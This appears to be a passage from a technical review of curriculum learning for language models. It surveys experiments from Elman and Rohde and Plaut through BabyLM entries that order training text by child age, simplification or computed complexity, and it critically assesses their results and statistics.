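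The psychologist Elissa Newport had already proposed in 1990 that children may learn languages better than adults because they can take in less, an idea known as "less is more". The later in childhood people first encounter a language, the less proficient they eventually become, and this decline is roughly linear until it levels off in adulthood. One explanation is that an ability specific to language fades. Newport looked more closely at another, that general mental abilities interfere with language learning as they grow. As Elman summarises her argument, the number of possible pairings between pieces of words and pieces of meaning grows exponentially with the number of forms the learner keeps in mind. A child with a small short-term memory has fewer pairings to consider. Late learners tend to use fixed forms without having analysed their parts, while young children more often leave parts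 out.

Newport's hypothesis is about the learner, so Elman's memory experiment tests it more directly than his staged sentences do. Newport's later work, *Statistical language learning* (2016), also describes a difference between learners. In a made-up language, "ka" followed nouns 67% of the time and "po" 33%, with no pattern to predict which. Adults reproduced these proportions almost exactly, but young children used "ka" about 90% of the time. A language model minimizes its loss by giving "ka" a probability of 0.67, so standard training rewards the adults' behaviour whatever the order of the sentences.

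### Rohde and Plaut's replication

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained networks with the same architecture on similar languages, but changed the grammar and the training settings. Their grammar included constraints based on meaning. For example, only dogs could bark, and only people could walk something else, and they could walk only dogs. Across five versions of the language, the share of relative clauses that obeyed these constraints ranged from 0% to 100%. A sixth version had no such constraints and was close to Elman's language.

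The training settings differed in several ways:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | between −0.001 and 0.001 | between −1 and 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (carrying over part of the last update) | none | 0.9 |
| Outputs | separate values for each word | probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence, here the same as the loss of a modern language model |

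One group of networks trained for 25 passes on a corpus with 75% complex sentences. The other made five passes each through corpora with 0%, 25% and 50% complex sentences, then ten through the 75% corpus. Both groups finished with one more pass at the lower learning rate, for a total of 26 passes each. Rohde and Plaut ran each method 20 times on each of the six languages, 240 runs in all, and averaged the best 16 of every 20.

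Starting with simple sentences did not improve results in any of the six languages, and overall it made them clearly worse (p < 0.001). The disadvantage was larger when all relative clauses obeyed the meaning constraints than when none had to. The networks that started simple also assigned more probability to impossible words at positions 5 to 14 in the sentence, where embedded clauses usually fall. So starting simple did not help with long-distance dependencies, which were the reason for Elman's experiment.

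Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first on their own, and then build longer ones on top of them. A network that starts with only simple sentences develops representations that it has to rebuild when relative clauses appear. Meaning constraints make the full language easier to learn from the start, because the words inside a relative clause are clues to the noun outside it. To find a case where a simple start helped, they had to remove every connection between the main clause and the relative clause, including agreement, and make all the sentences in the final corpus complex. The simple start then reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064.

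Elman's training settings probably explain part of the conflict. With such small starting weights, every hidden unit outputs about 0.5 whatever the word, the same value Elman used to wipe the memory, so his network began with almost no record of earlier words. Rohde and Plaut trained networks on a close copy of his language with settings similar to his. When the networks saw the full language from the start, their squared error was 0.088, about 20 times as high as with Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Starting with simple sentences raised the error to 0.107. The settings can therefore explain why Elman's network failed on the full language, but not why it succeeded with staged sentences, which Rohde and Plaut could not explain either.

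The published scores don't settle the matter. Elman judged his network against probabilities estimated by counting, which are unreliable for long sentences because most long sentences occur only once. Rohde and Plaut's counting model, built from 250,000 sentences, diverged from the true probabilities by 1.086, while their networks diverged by 0.024. A network could therefore learn the grammar well and still score poorly by Elman's measure.

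The 1997 experiments did not test limited memory. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), Rohde and Plaut reported that neither simple input nor limited memory was necessary, and that both hindered learning as the language became more like English.

### A growing vocabulary

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the method its name and tried it on real text. Their language model read five-word windows from Wikipedia, 631 million in total, and gave each a score f. Training pushed the score of a real window s at least one point above that of the same window with a random last word w:

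loss = max(0, 1 − f(s) + f(s_w)).

The curriculum ranked windows of text by how common their rarest word was. On the first pass, the model trained only on the 270 million windows made up entirely of the 5,000 most common words. The vocabulary grew to 10,000 words on the second pass (370 million windows), then to 15,000 and 20,000. The baseline used all 20,000 words from the beginning.

For each test window, the model ranked the 20,000 words as candidates for the last position. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved from about 16.9 to 16.1. The curriculum model did worse than the baseline for the first billion updates, when it had not yet seen the rarer words. It overtook the baseline soon after the vocabulary reached full size, and its lead kept growing.

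Bengio and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but they don't mention repeated runs of the language model, so their test may not account for variation between random seeds. The curriculum model was also trained more on common words, which make up most of any text, and this could explain some of the gain.

Their explanation is based on optimisation. A network's loss, as a function of its weights, is like a landscape with many valleys, and training moves downhill until it settles in one that may not be the deepest. To address this, continuation methods use a family of functions C_λ(θ), where θ stands for the weights. C₀ is a smoothed version of the loss that is easy to minimise, and C₁ is the actual loss. The method finds a minimum of C₀ and follows it as λ slowly rises to 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest that easy examples provide something like the smoothed loss, so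 that a curriculum both speeds up training and leads to a better minimum.

They did not check whether the loss on common words is smoother. Their best evidence that starting with simple examples leads to better minima comes from images. A network that first learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles later did better on rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all kinds, across 20 random seeds. A network that trained on both sets together from the start did worse, so the extra examples alone don't explain the improvement.

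This is close to Elman's idea that early learning narrows the range of solutions. Rohde and Plaut's objection also applies, because the valley that suits simple sentences may be the wrong one for complex sentences. Bengio and colleagues accept that some curricula are useless for some tasks and cite Rohde and Plaut's result as an example.

### Sentence length and word order

Artificial languages are still useful because the experimenter can change one feature at a time. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) used 96 of them to test whether a curriculum changes which word orders are easy to learn. The languages combine the six possible orders of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O) with four two-way choices, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns (6 × 2⁴ = 96). Small marker words identify the subject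 and object, so "John touched Lisa" is "John ga touch Lisa o" in an English-like language and "John ga Lisa o touch" in a Japanese-like one.

For each language, the training set had 80,000 sentences of three to eight words. The curriculum had six stages, one for each length, from shortest to longest. To limit forgetting, each earlier length made up 5% of every later stage, so the last stage was 75% eight-word sentences. El-Naggar and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory) and a small Transformer (the architecture behind GPT and BERT), each with three random seeds. They took the results for shuffled data from their earlier study.

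All three types of model had higher perplexity with the curriculum on new sentences of three to eight words. This is not surprising, because the last stage never returned to an even mixture of lengths. On sentences of 11 to 20 words, longer than any in training, the curriculum lowered the LSTM's perplexity for all six basic orders and the Transformer's for five of them. El-Naggar and colleagues describe the results on longer sentences in general as comparable or better, but on sentences of 9 or 10 words both recurrent models did worse with every order:

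| Basic order | Share of natural languages | Recurrent network, shuffled | Recurrent network, curriculum | LSTM, shuffled | LSTM, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 54% | 67.8 | 80.3 | 85.9 | 95.6 |
| SVO | 23% | 66.7 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 101.9 |
| VSO | 12% | 69.0 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 119.8 |
| VOS | 5% | 69.4 | 78.1 | 97.9 | 117.7 |
| OSV | 4% | 67.9 | 84.5 | 91.7 | 102.3 |
| OVS | 1% | 69.6 | 76.6 | 97.5 | 112.4 |

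The curriculum changed which word orders were easy. For the plain recurrent network with shuffled data, SVO (the English order) had the lowest perplexity and OVS, the rarest order in the world, had the highest. With the curriculum, OVS had the lowest and SVO the second highest. A negative correlation between perplexity and how common a word order is means that common orders are easier. Across all 96 languages, this correlation went from −0.17 to +0.21 for the plain network and weakened from −0.31 to −0.20 for the LSTM. With 96 languages, values around 0.2 are only just distinguishable from zero. But the ranking of the languages generally changed more between shuffled and curriculum training than between random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. On the longest sentences, common orders were easier with or without the curriculum.

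The curriculum also lowered accuracy on grammaticality tests. In distinguishing correct sentences from ones with the wrong type of verb, the plain recurrent network's accuracy fell from 77% to 63%, and the other two models each lost about seven points. El-Naggar and colleagues used the same settings as in their shuffled runs, including a falling learning rate. Other settings might have suited the curriculum better.

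If ordering by length resembles how children learn, earlier studies that used shuffled text may have overestimated how well the learning biases of such networks explain why some word orders are common. El-Naggar and colleagues also consider that length may be too crude a measure, and suggest ordering sentences by the complexity of their constructions instead.

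## Ordering by audience, with speech to younger children or simplified text first

When people talk to a toddler or rewrite an article for learners, they use shorter sentences and fewer different words, and they avoid some constructions. An experimenter who orders text by its intended audience can use all these adjustments without scoring each sentence. Audience labels often exist already. CHILDES transcripts give the child's age, and many Simple English Wikipedia articles have a counterpart in the standard English Wikipedia.

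### Speech in order of the child's age

*BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021) trained a small encoder on about 5 million words of American English speech to children aged one to six. The model was tested on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs like BLiMP but limited to words in the model's small vocabulary. It got 80.5% right, while RoBERTa-base, a standard encoder trained on 30 billion words, got 81.0%. Much of this success came from the training method rather than the text. Encoders usually have to predict some words that they can already see, and removing this requirement raised accuracy from 56.4% to 80.5%.

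Huebner and colleagues also tried the transcripts in order of the child's age. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (Opper, Morrison and Siddharth, 2023) reports that age order led to better grammar than the reversed curriculum but did not beat random order. Huebner and colleagues attributed this to a lack of varied vocabulary within each batch. BabyBERTa trained on 16 sentences at a time, and in age order all 16 may come from one conversation about the same few toys.

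Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, ran a larger test, mainly with GPT-2. Their CHILDES corpus had 29 million words from about 11,000 conversations, including what the children said. Because about 90% of it involved children aged 2 to 5, they also had GPT-4 write TinyDialogues, a corpus of the same size with equal amounts of conversation involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. Its average utterance grows from 8 words at age 2 to 20 at age 15.

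A model that passes through an age-ordered corpus 20 times returns to the youngest children 20 times, which could wash out any effect of the order. Feng and colleagues avoided this with a phased schedule. They cut CHILDES into five blocks by age and TinyDialogues into four, and trained ten times on each block before moving to the next. The table gives accuracy on Zorro in percent, with the standard deviation across three seeds:

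| Corpus | Youngest first | Oldest first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 75.6 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 1.3 | 76.9 ± 1.1 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.2 ± 0.1 | 77.7 ± 0.2 | 79.5 ± 2.1 |

Youngest-first order was the worst of the three on CHILDES and worse than random order on TinyDialogues, but most of the gaps are no larger than one or two standard deviations. Feng and colleagues call the effect of order negligible, although their significance tests give p-values of practically zero for every Zorro comparison. Those tests compare the models' answers to individual test sentences, and with so many sentences even a tiny difference between two particular sets of runs will count as significant. They don't show that the difference would reappear with new seeds.

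The order did affect the training loss. When speech to the youngest children came first, the loss rose slowly in waves, whereas it generally fell in the other two orders. The loss on held-out text ended at similar values in all three orders.

The phased schedule may have hurt performance. Ordinary training on CHILDES for up to 20 epochs gave 78.3% on Zorro, more than any of the three phased versions, though it also used more passes through the text. A RoBERTa encoder failed to train properly with the phased schedule and scored 54–56% on CHILDES in every order, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about age order for encoders.

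Feng and colleagues also shuffled the utterances within each conversation. On CHILDES this lowered GPT-2's Zorro accuracy from 78.3% to 77.3% and RoBERTa's from 58.4% to 56.0%, and made both models worse at judging which words have similar meanings. On TinyDialogues it made little difference. One likely reason is that utterances in CHILDES average about four words, so a model needs the neighbouring utterances to make sense of them. The differences in grammar scores are small, and RoBERTa had only two seeds, but they suggest that any curriculum that sorts single sentences, such as by length or construction, could also harm learning, because it breaks up conversations as thoroughly as shuffling does.

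The choice of text mattered more than its order. Trained on the same number of words from each source, GPT-2 scored 82.9% on Zorro with the BabyLM mixture, 81.0% with film and television subtitles, and 78.3% with CHILDES.

### Whether speech to children becomes more complex

Ordering speech by the child's age gives an easy-to-hard curriculum only if older children hear harder sentences. Developmental studies report that they do, but the trend is weak in CHILDES as a whole. Güven and colleagues parsed the corpus and used search patterns to count constructions at each age. Complex constructions, such as infinitives and relative clauses, rose from 14.6% of sentences at ages one to two to 23.8% at five to six, but they also made up 21% of speech to babies who did not yet talk. Simple subject-verb constructions peaked at 48.9% between ages one and two, declined, then rose again between five and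 six. Güven and colleagues found no clear developmental pattern in these figures.

They suggest several reasons. CHILDES combines 58 smaller collections. Children of the same age can be at quite different stages of development, and their families differ in dialect and social background. Some sessions record free play, and others record book reading, which has more complex language. Sorting all of CHILDES by age therefore also partly sorts it by research project and activity.

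Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, found clearer trends within part of a single collection from Manchester. CAIT is a set of programs for analysing conversations between children and adults. Its parser learned from about 48,000 sentences that linguists had corrected by hand, and its construction tagger assigns each utterance to one of nine types with about 92% accuracy. Padovani and colleagues set aside fragments and fixed phrases such as "Hello!" and followed the remaining types from age two to age five, in three-month steps:

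| Construction | Adults speaking to the child | The child |
|---|---|---|
| Complex utterances (two or more verbs with their own clauses) | steady rise | rise |
| Questions | less frequent after the youngest age group | rise, especially "wh" questions |
| Ordinary statements with one clause | rise from age two to three, then stable | transitive ones frequent early, then give way to complex utterances |
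| Imperatives | no trend reported | most frequent type at the youngest age |

Adults use more complex sentences as children get older, at least in this collection. Questions follow opposite trends in the two columns. Adults ask many when the child is youngest, while children use more of them as they get older. A curriculum would therefore put questions early if it imitated what children hear, and later if it imitated what they say. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* points out that a large part of CHILDES is the children's own speech. Leaving that speech in the training data, as Feng and colleagues did, mixes the two trends.

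The counts also depend heavily on the method. Huebner and colleagues classify at least 40% of the sentences in their CHILDES corpus as questions, while Güven and colleagues, using patterns, identify only 7.8% in theirs. The corpora differ, and the patterns leave 29% of CHILDES sentences unclassified.

### Ordering constructions and removing unclassifiable sentences

Since age was a poor guide to syntax, Güven and colleagues ordered sentences from the whole BabyLM corpus by grammatical construction. They took the order from a study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children, in which simple subject-verb sentences came first, then questions, then relative and embedded clauses. They trained GPT-2 for one epoch in seven ways, each with four seeds.

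The full corpus had 131 million tokens, but all five curricula used only the sentences that matched one of the patterns, which totaled 77 million tokens. Güven and colleagues therefore needed two random baselines, one for the full corpus and one for the classified sentences, to separate the effect of selecting sentences from the effect of ordering them.

In the table, entity tracking measures whether a model can follow changes to the things a text describes, and the adjective task measures whether it forms nouns from made-up adjectives as people do. The last column measures how well the model's predictions match people's eye movements during reading. Higher is better throughout:

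| Training text and order | BLiMP | Entity tracking | Made-up adjectives | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus, random | 70.2 ± 0.2 | 20.7 ± 6.1 | 51.1 ± 7.8 | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| Classified sentences, random | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 41.2 ± 1.2 | 68.9 ± 1.6 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |
| Simple, then questions, then complex | 69.9 ± 0.9 | 32.3 ± 6.7 | 65.1 ± 1.7 | 0.64 ± 0.16 |
| Simple, then complex | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 31.7 ± 8.8 | 62.1 ± 3.7 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
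| Gradual change from simple to complex | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 2.5 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 0.42 ± 0.06 |
| Three stages, then a mixed review | 70.0 ± 0.6 | 37.8 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 3.3 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Mixed start, three stages, mixed review | 70.4 ± 0.5 | 37.8 ± 4.4 | 65.5 ± 4.6 | 0.39 ± 0.04 |

Restricting the corpus to classified sentences doubled the entity-tracking score and raised the adjective score by 18 points, with about 40% fewer training steps. None of the curricula beat random order in the first three columns. On entity tracking, the two curricula with the sharpest stages did worst, and those that mixed simple and complex sentences for part of the training came closer to the random baseline. The two sharply staged curricula had the best eye-movement scores, but this is weak evidence given the four seeds and large spread.

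The learning rate fell steadily throughout the single epoch, which may have put the strict simple-to-complex orders at a disadvantage. The two baselines also differed in formatting. Güven and colleagues removed speaker labels, such as the tag for "mother", before parsing, so only the full corpus still had them. They think this explains why the model trained on the full corpus did better on some additional BLiMP questions about dialogue, which contain such labels. Some of the gain from the classified text could also come from its cleaner formatting rather than the choice of sentences.

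A second experiment tested whether simple sentences prepare a model for complex ones. Güven and colleagues trained separate models on 2 million tokens from each of eight construction groups and measured each model's perplexity on the other seven. Models trained on simple subject-verb sentences did worst. Those trained on complex constructions transferred better, though mostly to other complex constructions, and linked clauses (with words like "but" or "because") gave the best overall result. All the perplexities were very high, averaging 962 on unseen groups even for the best model, so the models had learned little. Still, the results don't support Elman's idea that simple sentences prepare a model for complex ones.

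### Simple Wikipedia before ordinary Wikipedia

Writers of simplified articles rely on their own judgement of what readers will find easy, rather than the order in which children learn constructions. Toborek, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, tested whether this judgement makes a better curriculum than computed scores. They trained BERT-tiny, a two-layer encoder, on articles from Simple English Wikipedia (3.4 million tokens) and their counterparts from ordinary English Wikipedia (3.8 million).

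In the main curriculum, the model trained on the simple articles until it stopped improving and then on the ordinary ones. A second version moved from the simple articles to both kinds together. For comparison, Toborek and colleagues used the growing-pool schedule of Platanios and co-workers with three computed scores, and with random scores as a control. The table gives the average perplexity over 15 seeds, where lower is better:

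| Training | All text | Simple text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, shuffled | 69.6 | 64.2 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary text only | 69.3 | 59.5 | 81.8 |
| Simple, then ordinary | 65.3 | 57.8 | 74.4 |
| Simple, then both | 66.4 | 63.3 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary, then simple | 70.3 | 59.2 | 81.7 |
| Growing pool, sentence length | 69.1 | 63.8 | 76.4 |
| Growing pool, word rarity | 66.7 | 62.5 | 74.1 |
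| Growing pool, Flesch Reading Ease | 68.1 | 62.5 | 75.3 |
| Growing pool, random scores | 68.1 | 63.1 | 75.2 |

Training on simple articles and then ordinary ones lowered overall perplexity from 69.6 to 65.3, a statistically significant improvement. The standard deviation between runs was between 4 and 5, as large as the improvement, so an experiment with two or three seeds could easily have missed it. None of the growing-pool curricula was significantly better than shuffled text.

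Toborek and colleagues conclude that human judgement reflects something that the scores don't measure. The scores distinguish the two kinds of article poorly. For example, "Today, most automotive diesels are turbocharged" comes from a simple article but has rare words, while "The history of poker is the subject of some debate" comes from an ordinary article and has common ones.

But the schedules also differed. The growing pool reached the full corpus after 50,000 of about 670,000 steps, so the computed scores affected only about the first 7% of training, whereas the simple articles were the only training data for a whole stage. A fairer comparison would also spend a whole stage on only the easier half of the corpus, ranked by word rarity, for instance. Even with its short curriculum, ordering by word rarity reached an overall perplexity of 66.7, close to the 66.4 from training on simple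 articles and then on both kinds.

The reversed curriculum is also a weaker control than it seems. Its three perplexities are almost the same as those of the model trained only on ordinary text, and it took just 3–4% more updates. Training stopped when validation loss stopped improving, so the second stage, on simple articles, probably ended soon after it began. The successful curriculum took 17% more updates than shuffled training. These results cover only a tiny model's perplexity on Wikipedia, not its grammar.

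*CurLL* (2025) extends staged text to a much larger scale, with a synthetic corpus of 23.4 billion tokens in five stages covering ages 5 to 10. It divides 32 broad skills into 128 sub-skills and more than 1,300 specific indicators, and records which skills depend on which others. Vocabulary and skills become harder from stage to stage. Each stage has 2.1 to 6.8 billion tokens of short texts, comprehension questions, skill tests and instructions with responses.

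The *CurLL* corpus is mainly for measuring what a model forgets when it moves to a new stage, and whether early stages help with later ones or the reverse. Training a 135-million-parameter model on the stages separately, all together, or one after another revealed trade-offs in skill retention and transfer efficiency. The corpus has roughly 200 times as much text as the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, so it is far from a child's experience.

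### Simple language and hierarchical rules

A model can score well on minimal pairs without having learned the rule a linguist would write down. To turn "The dog has barked" into a question, a speaker moves "has" to the front. Two rules fit this example: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog that can swim has barked", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim has barked?", and the second produces "Has the dog that can swim barked?" Linguists call the second rule hierarchical because it depends on sentence structure rather than word order.

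In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) tested whether simple language makes models prefer the hierarchical rule. They pretrained models to fill in missing stretches of text, fine-tuned them on sentences for which both rules work, and tested them on sentences that separate the rules. After pretraining on 5 million words of CHILDES, their best model began the question with the correct verb 73% of the time. The same architecture did so 46% of the time after 10 million words of Wikipedia. Models needed about 100 million words of Simple English Wikipedia or general web text, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia, to get above 50%.

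This is a large difference in sample efficiency, but part of it could be because questions are common in speech to children and almost absent from Wikipedia. The frequency of questions can't easily explain why Simple English Wikipedia also beat ordinary Wikipedia, since both contain hardly any. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, most models did much better and the differences between corpora were smaller.

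Mueller and Linzen repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds but pretrained each model only once. Their models pretrained on Wikipedia scored 46% with 10 million words and 27% with 100 million. It seems unlikely that more text of the same kind made the model worse, so scores on this test may vary widely from one pretraining run to another.

Adding CHILDES to a larger corpus didn't help. Accuracy on questions went from 27% to 20% when it was added to Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% when it was added to web text. Mueller and Linzen do not consider these differences significant. They suggest that the two styles may be too different to learn from at the same time, and propose training on speech to children until the model tends to apply hierarchical rules, then on ordinary text.

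### The value of speech to children

The proposal assumes that speech to children teaches grammar especially well. Huebner and colleagues had found some evidence for this. With the same number of training steps, BabyBERTa scored 77.2% on Zorro after training on CHILDES and 73.0% after training on Wikipedia. It scored highest, 79.0%, after training on news articles that professionals had rewritten for schoolchildren. The Wikipedia model scored lower mainly on questions.

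Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in English, French and German. They trained small GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on 2.3 to 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia, with three seeds each. Besides BLiMP and Zorro, they used CLAMS, a set of minimal pairs about agreement between subject and verb. The table gives accuracy in percent:

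| Test | GPT-2, CHILDES | GPT-2, Wikipedia | RoBERTa, CHILDES | RoBERTa, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61 | 61 | 59 | 59 |
| Zorro | 76 | 69 | 66 | 67 |
| CLAMS, English | 60 | 71 | 57 | 63 |
| CLAMS, French | 64 | 80 | 59 | 69 |
| CLAMS, German | 69 | 81 | 70 | 75 |

CHILDES had a clear advantage only for GPT-2 on Zorro, again partly because of questions. Wikipedia won every comparison on agreement.

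Vocabulary could explain this, because a model may fail on a word it has rarely seen, and "surgeon" occurs only three times in the CHILDES training text. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote new agreement tests, called FIT-CLAMS, using only nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora. One set took its words from across the frequency range of CHILDES and the other from across that of Wikipedia. A typical pair contrasts "the farmer next to the guards arrives" with "the farmers next to the guards arrives". They tested only GPT-2, which had done better overall. The Wikipedia model still beat the CHILDES model on the words chosen from CHILDES, which should have favoured the CHILDES model. It scored 72% in English, 86% in French and 83% in German, compared with 63%, 78% and 73% for the CHILDES model.

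Güven and colleagues attribute this to how rare relative clauses are in CHILDES. The hardest agreement tests place a relative clause between the subject and the verb, but only 0.8% of the sentences in CHILDES contain one, compared with 11.5% in Simple English Wikipedia. Although its language suits beginners, CHILDES gives a model few examples of the construction.

Agreement is a small part of grammar, and results differ on other tests. *A retrospective analysis* cites a 2026 study by Xiulin Yang and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned more from a corpus with 75% transcribed speech than from Wikipedia. But it also cites work in which models trained on CHILDES failed to prefer the hierarchical rule for questions, contrary to what Mueller and Linzen found with a different method.

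Some of the benefits of training on speech to children may come from conversation in general. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained GPT-2 on equal amounts of speech to children, conversation between adults, general written English and Wikipedia. They then tested whether the models preferred the right verb, for example "sit" over "try" in "You can sit out here by me on the other stool". When they scrambled the word order of the training sentences, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points for speech to children. The drop was 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for general written English, but not significantly different for adult conversation. If this holds more widely, a curriculum could start with any kind of conversation, which is much easier to collect than speech to toddlers.

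A corpus that teaches less grammar overall could still make a good first stage. Opper and colleagues tested this by training a BabyBERTa-style encoder on the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus, with transcribed speech for 60,000 steps and then speech and written text together for another 60,000. The model scored higher on the main BLiMP tasks than one that started with written text, but only about as well as the random baseline.

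They think the random baseline did well because it already favoured simple language. Speech made up 56% of the tokens in the corpus but 80% of the lines, because its lines are short. The software picked lines at random, so four out of five training examples were speech throughout training.

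## Sorting sentences by computed complexity in the BabyLM challenges

Software can score any sentence for complexity, even without a record of a child's age or a simplified version of the text. Campos (2021), in *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling*, tested six such scores two years before the first BabyLM challenge and found no convincing evidence that any of them helped. Most BabyLM entries that sorted text this way did no better.

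### Six measures on Wikipedia text

Campos trained ELMo, a recurrent model that reads text in both directions, on two collections of high-quality Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 with about 2 million tokens and WikiText-103 with 103 million. The six measures were sentence length, the number of different parts of speech, dependency tree depth, and the frequency of a sentence's single words, word pairs and word triples. Training drew on a growing pool of data, like the one Platanios and co-workers designed, but this pool grew linearly. On WikiText-103, it started with the easiest 0.1% of the corpus and took about 100,000 steps to include the rest.

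Campos used two controls. One ranked the sentences at random. The other made the whole corpus available from the first step, so it had no order and differed from ordinary training only in how the software drew its batches. For example, the software could draw the same sentence twice before it had used all the others, and it padded short sentences to 20 tokens.

On WikiText-2, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 151. The whole-corpus control reached 770, the random ranking reached 2,105, and all six measures did even worse. On WikiText-103, ordinary training reached 36, while no curriculum got below 1,000. The new way of drawing batches must have caused much of the increase, since the control, which used no ordering, already had five times the perplexity of ordinary training on WikiText-2. Campos suspects that the models overfitted to the altered training data because of poorly chosen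 schedule settings. The chosen settings gave the lowest perplexity on the training text, a criterion that may favour schedules that stay on easy sentences for a long time.

The results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks scored here from 0 to 1, were closer. On the small corpus, the ordinary baseline scored 0.59, and ordering by four of the six measures raised the score to 0.63. But the whole-corpus control scored 0.62 and the random ranking 0.61, so order explains little of the gain. About half of the gain comes from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the baseline scored zero. Sentence length appears twice in the results, at 0.63 and 0.53. If these are two runs of the same curriculum, chance can change the score by more than twice as much as any of the orderings did. On the larger corpus, ordinary training scored highest, at 0.67, and everything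 else scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

### Ordering by sentence structure

In the 2023 BabyLM contest, 13 of 31 teams tried some form of curriculum, more than tried any other approach, according to the organisers' report, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

One of these teams, Oba, Haga and colleagues (2023), wanted to imitate the way adults' sentences become longer and more complex as a child grows. In *BabyLM Challenge: Curriculum learning based on sentence complexity approximating language acquisition*, they first removed titles, non-English sentences and sentences of more than 300 characters from the 10-million-word corpus. They then ranked the remaining sentences by length, number of phrases or tree depth, and trained a RoBERTa encoder on one block after another. Each block's share of the training steps was proportional to its length.

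The BLiMP scores in the table include five additional tests, mostly on dialogue and questions. A higher MSGS score means that the model relied more on grammar and less on surface features:

| Order of the cleaned text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.5 | 66.4 | 6.9 | 19.8 |
| Length, 4 blocks | 68.4 | 65.0 | −5.6 | 25.7 |
| Number of phrases, 4 blocks | 65.9 | 64.7 | −2.7 | 32.2 |
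| Tree depth, 3 blocks | 68.7 | 65.1 | 0.4 | 24.4 |
| Tree depth, 4 blocks | 68.3 | 65.9 | 3.3 | 27.4 |
| Tree depth, 6 blocks | 67.9 | 65.0 | 9.6 | 38.6 |
| Tree depth, 8 blocks | 67.9 | 65.1 | 0.3 | 40.2 |

Random order had the best BLiMP and GLUE scores and the lowest perplexity. Oba and colleagues also trained a model in random order on the uncleaned corpus, and cleaning alone raised the average over the three tests from 44.8 to 47.9. The four-block curriculum based on tree depth averaged 45.8, so it would have looked like a small improvement if compared only with the uncleaned baseline.

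Perplexity rose with the number of blocks, while BLiMP scores hardly changed. With more blocks, the last one contains a narrower range of very complex sentences, so the model probably drifts further from ordinary text before training ends. The learning rate also fell as the text got harder. The good MSGS score with six blocks is weak evidence for that schedule, because these models' scores on one MSGS subtask ranged from −93 to +33 and each model had only one seed.

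Mi compared measures based on dependencies between words with measures based on vocabulary. Each curriculum trained GPT-2 in ten stages, one for each source in the corpus, and was run with three seeds. Mi reports that the curricula did slightly better than ordinary training and that average dependency distance was the best measure overall.

However, these models had learned very little grammar. Averaged over the 12 BLiMP phenomena, ordinary training scored 45.5% and the six curricula scored between 46.5% and 49.1%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. The best official baseline trained on the same amount of text scored 63%. Mi looked at individual answers on words like "ever", which normally need a negative context, and found that the models had always chosen the sentence with "ever", whatever the context.

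A curriculum that ordered the sources at random scored 46.9%, so some of the small gain over ordinary training may come from dividing the text into stages. The measure with the highest average score describes how evenly the repetitions of a word are spread through a text. Mi ranked this measure last, based on the number of tasks with a statistically significant improvement. Both ways of ranking are reasonable, so the experiment can't show which measure is best.

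### Easy first, hard first and no order

Edman and Bylinina (2023), in *Too Much Information*, ran one of the better-controlled comparisons. They cut the 10-million-word corpus into pieces of equal length and computed six features for each piece: type-token ratio, average word rarity, maximum word rarity, punctuation density, average sentence length, and average word length. They scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and used the mean as the piece's complexity score.

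Each of their RoBERTa encoders trained on a third of the data, then on two thirds, then on all of it. One started with the easiest third, another with the hardest, and the last with a random third. All three had the same amount of text available at each point, so only the choice of text differed. The procedure ran twice, first with pieces of 32 tokens and then with pieces of 128.

The model that started with easy text had a lower loss than the random baseline at some stages, but the baseline eventually caught up. The reversed curriculum had the lowest loss for long stretches of training. By the end, the three models were almost equal on BLiMP. The table gives the overall accuracy in percent and four of the phenomena with larger gaps:

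| BLiMP phenomenon | Easy first | Random | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies | 75.9 | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| Island effects (limits on where a moved phrase can come from) | 54.9 | 53.5 | 62.1 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 86.2 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Words that need a negative context, such as "ever" | 67.1 | 70.5 | 66.8 |
| Average of all 12 phenomena | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.0 |

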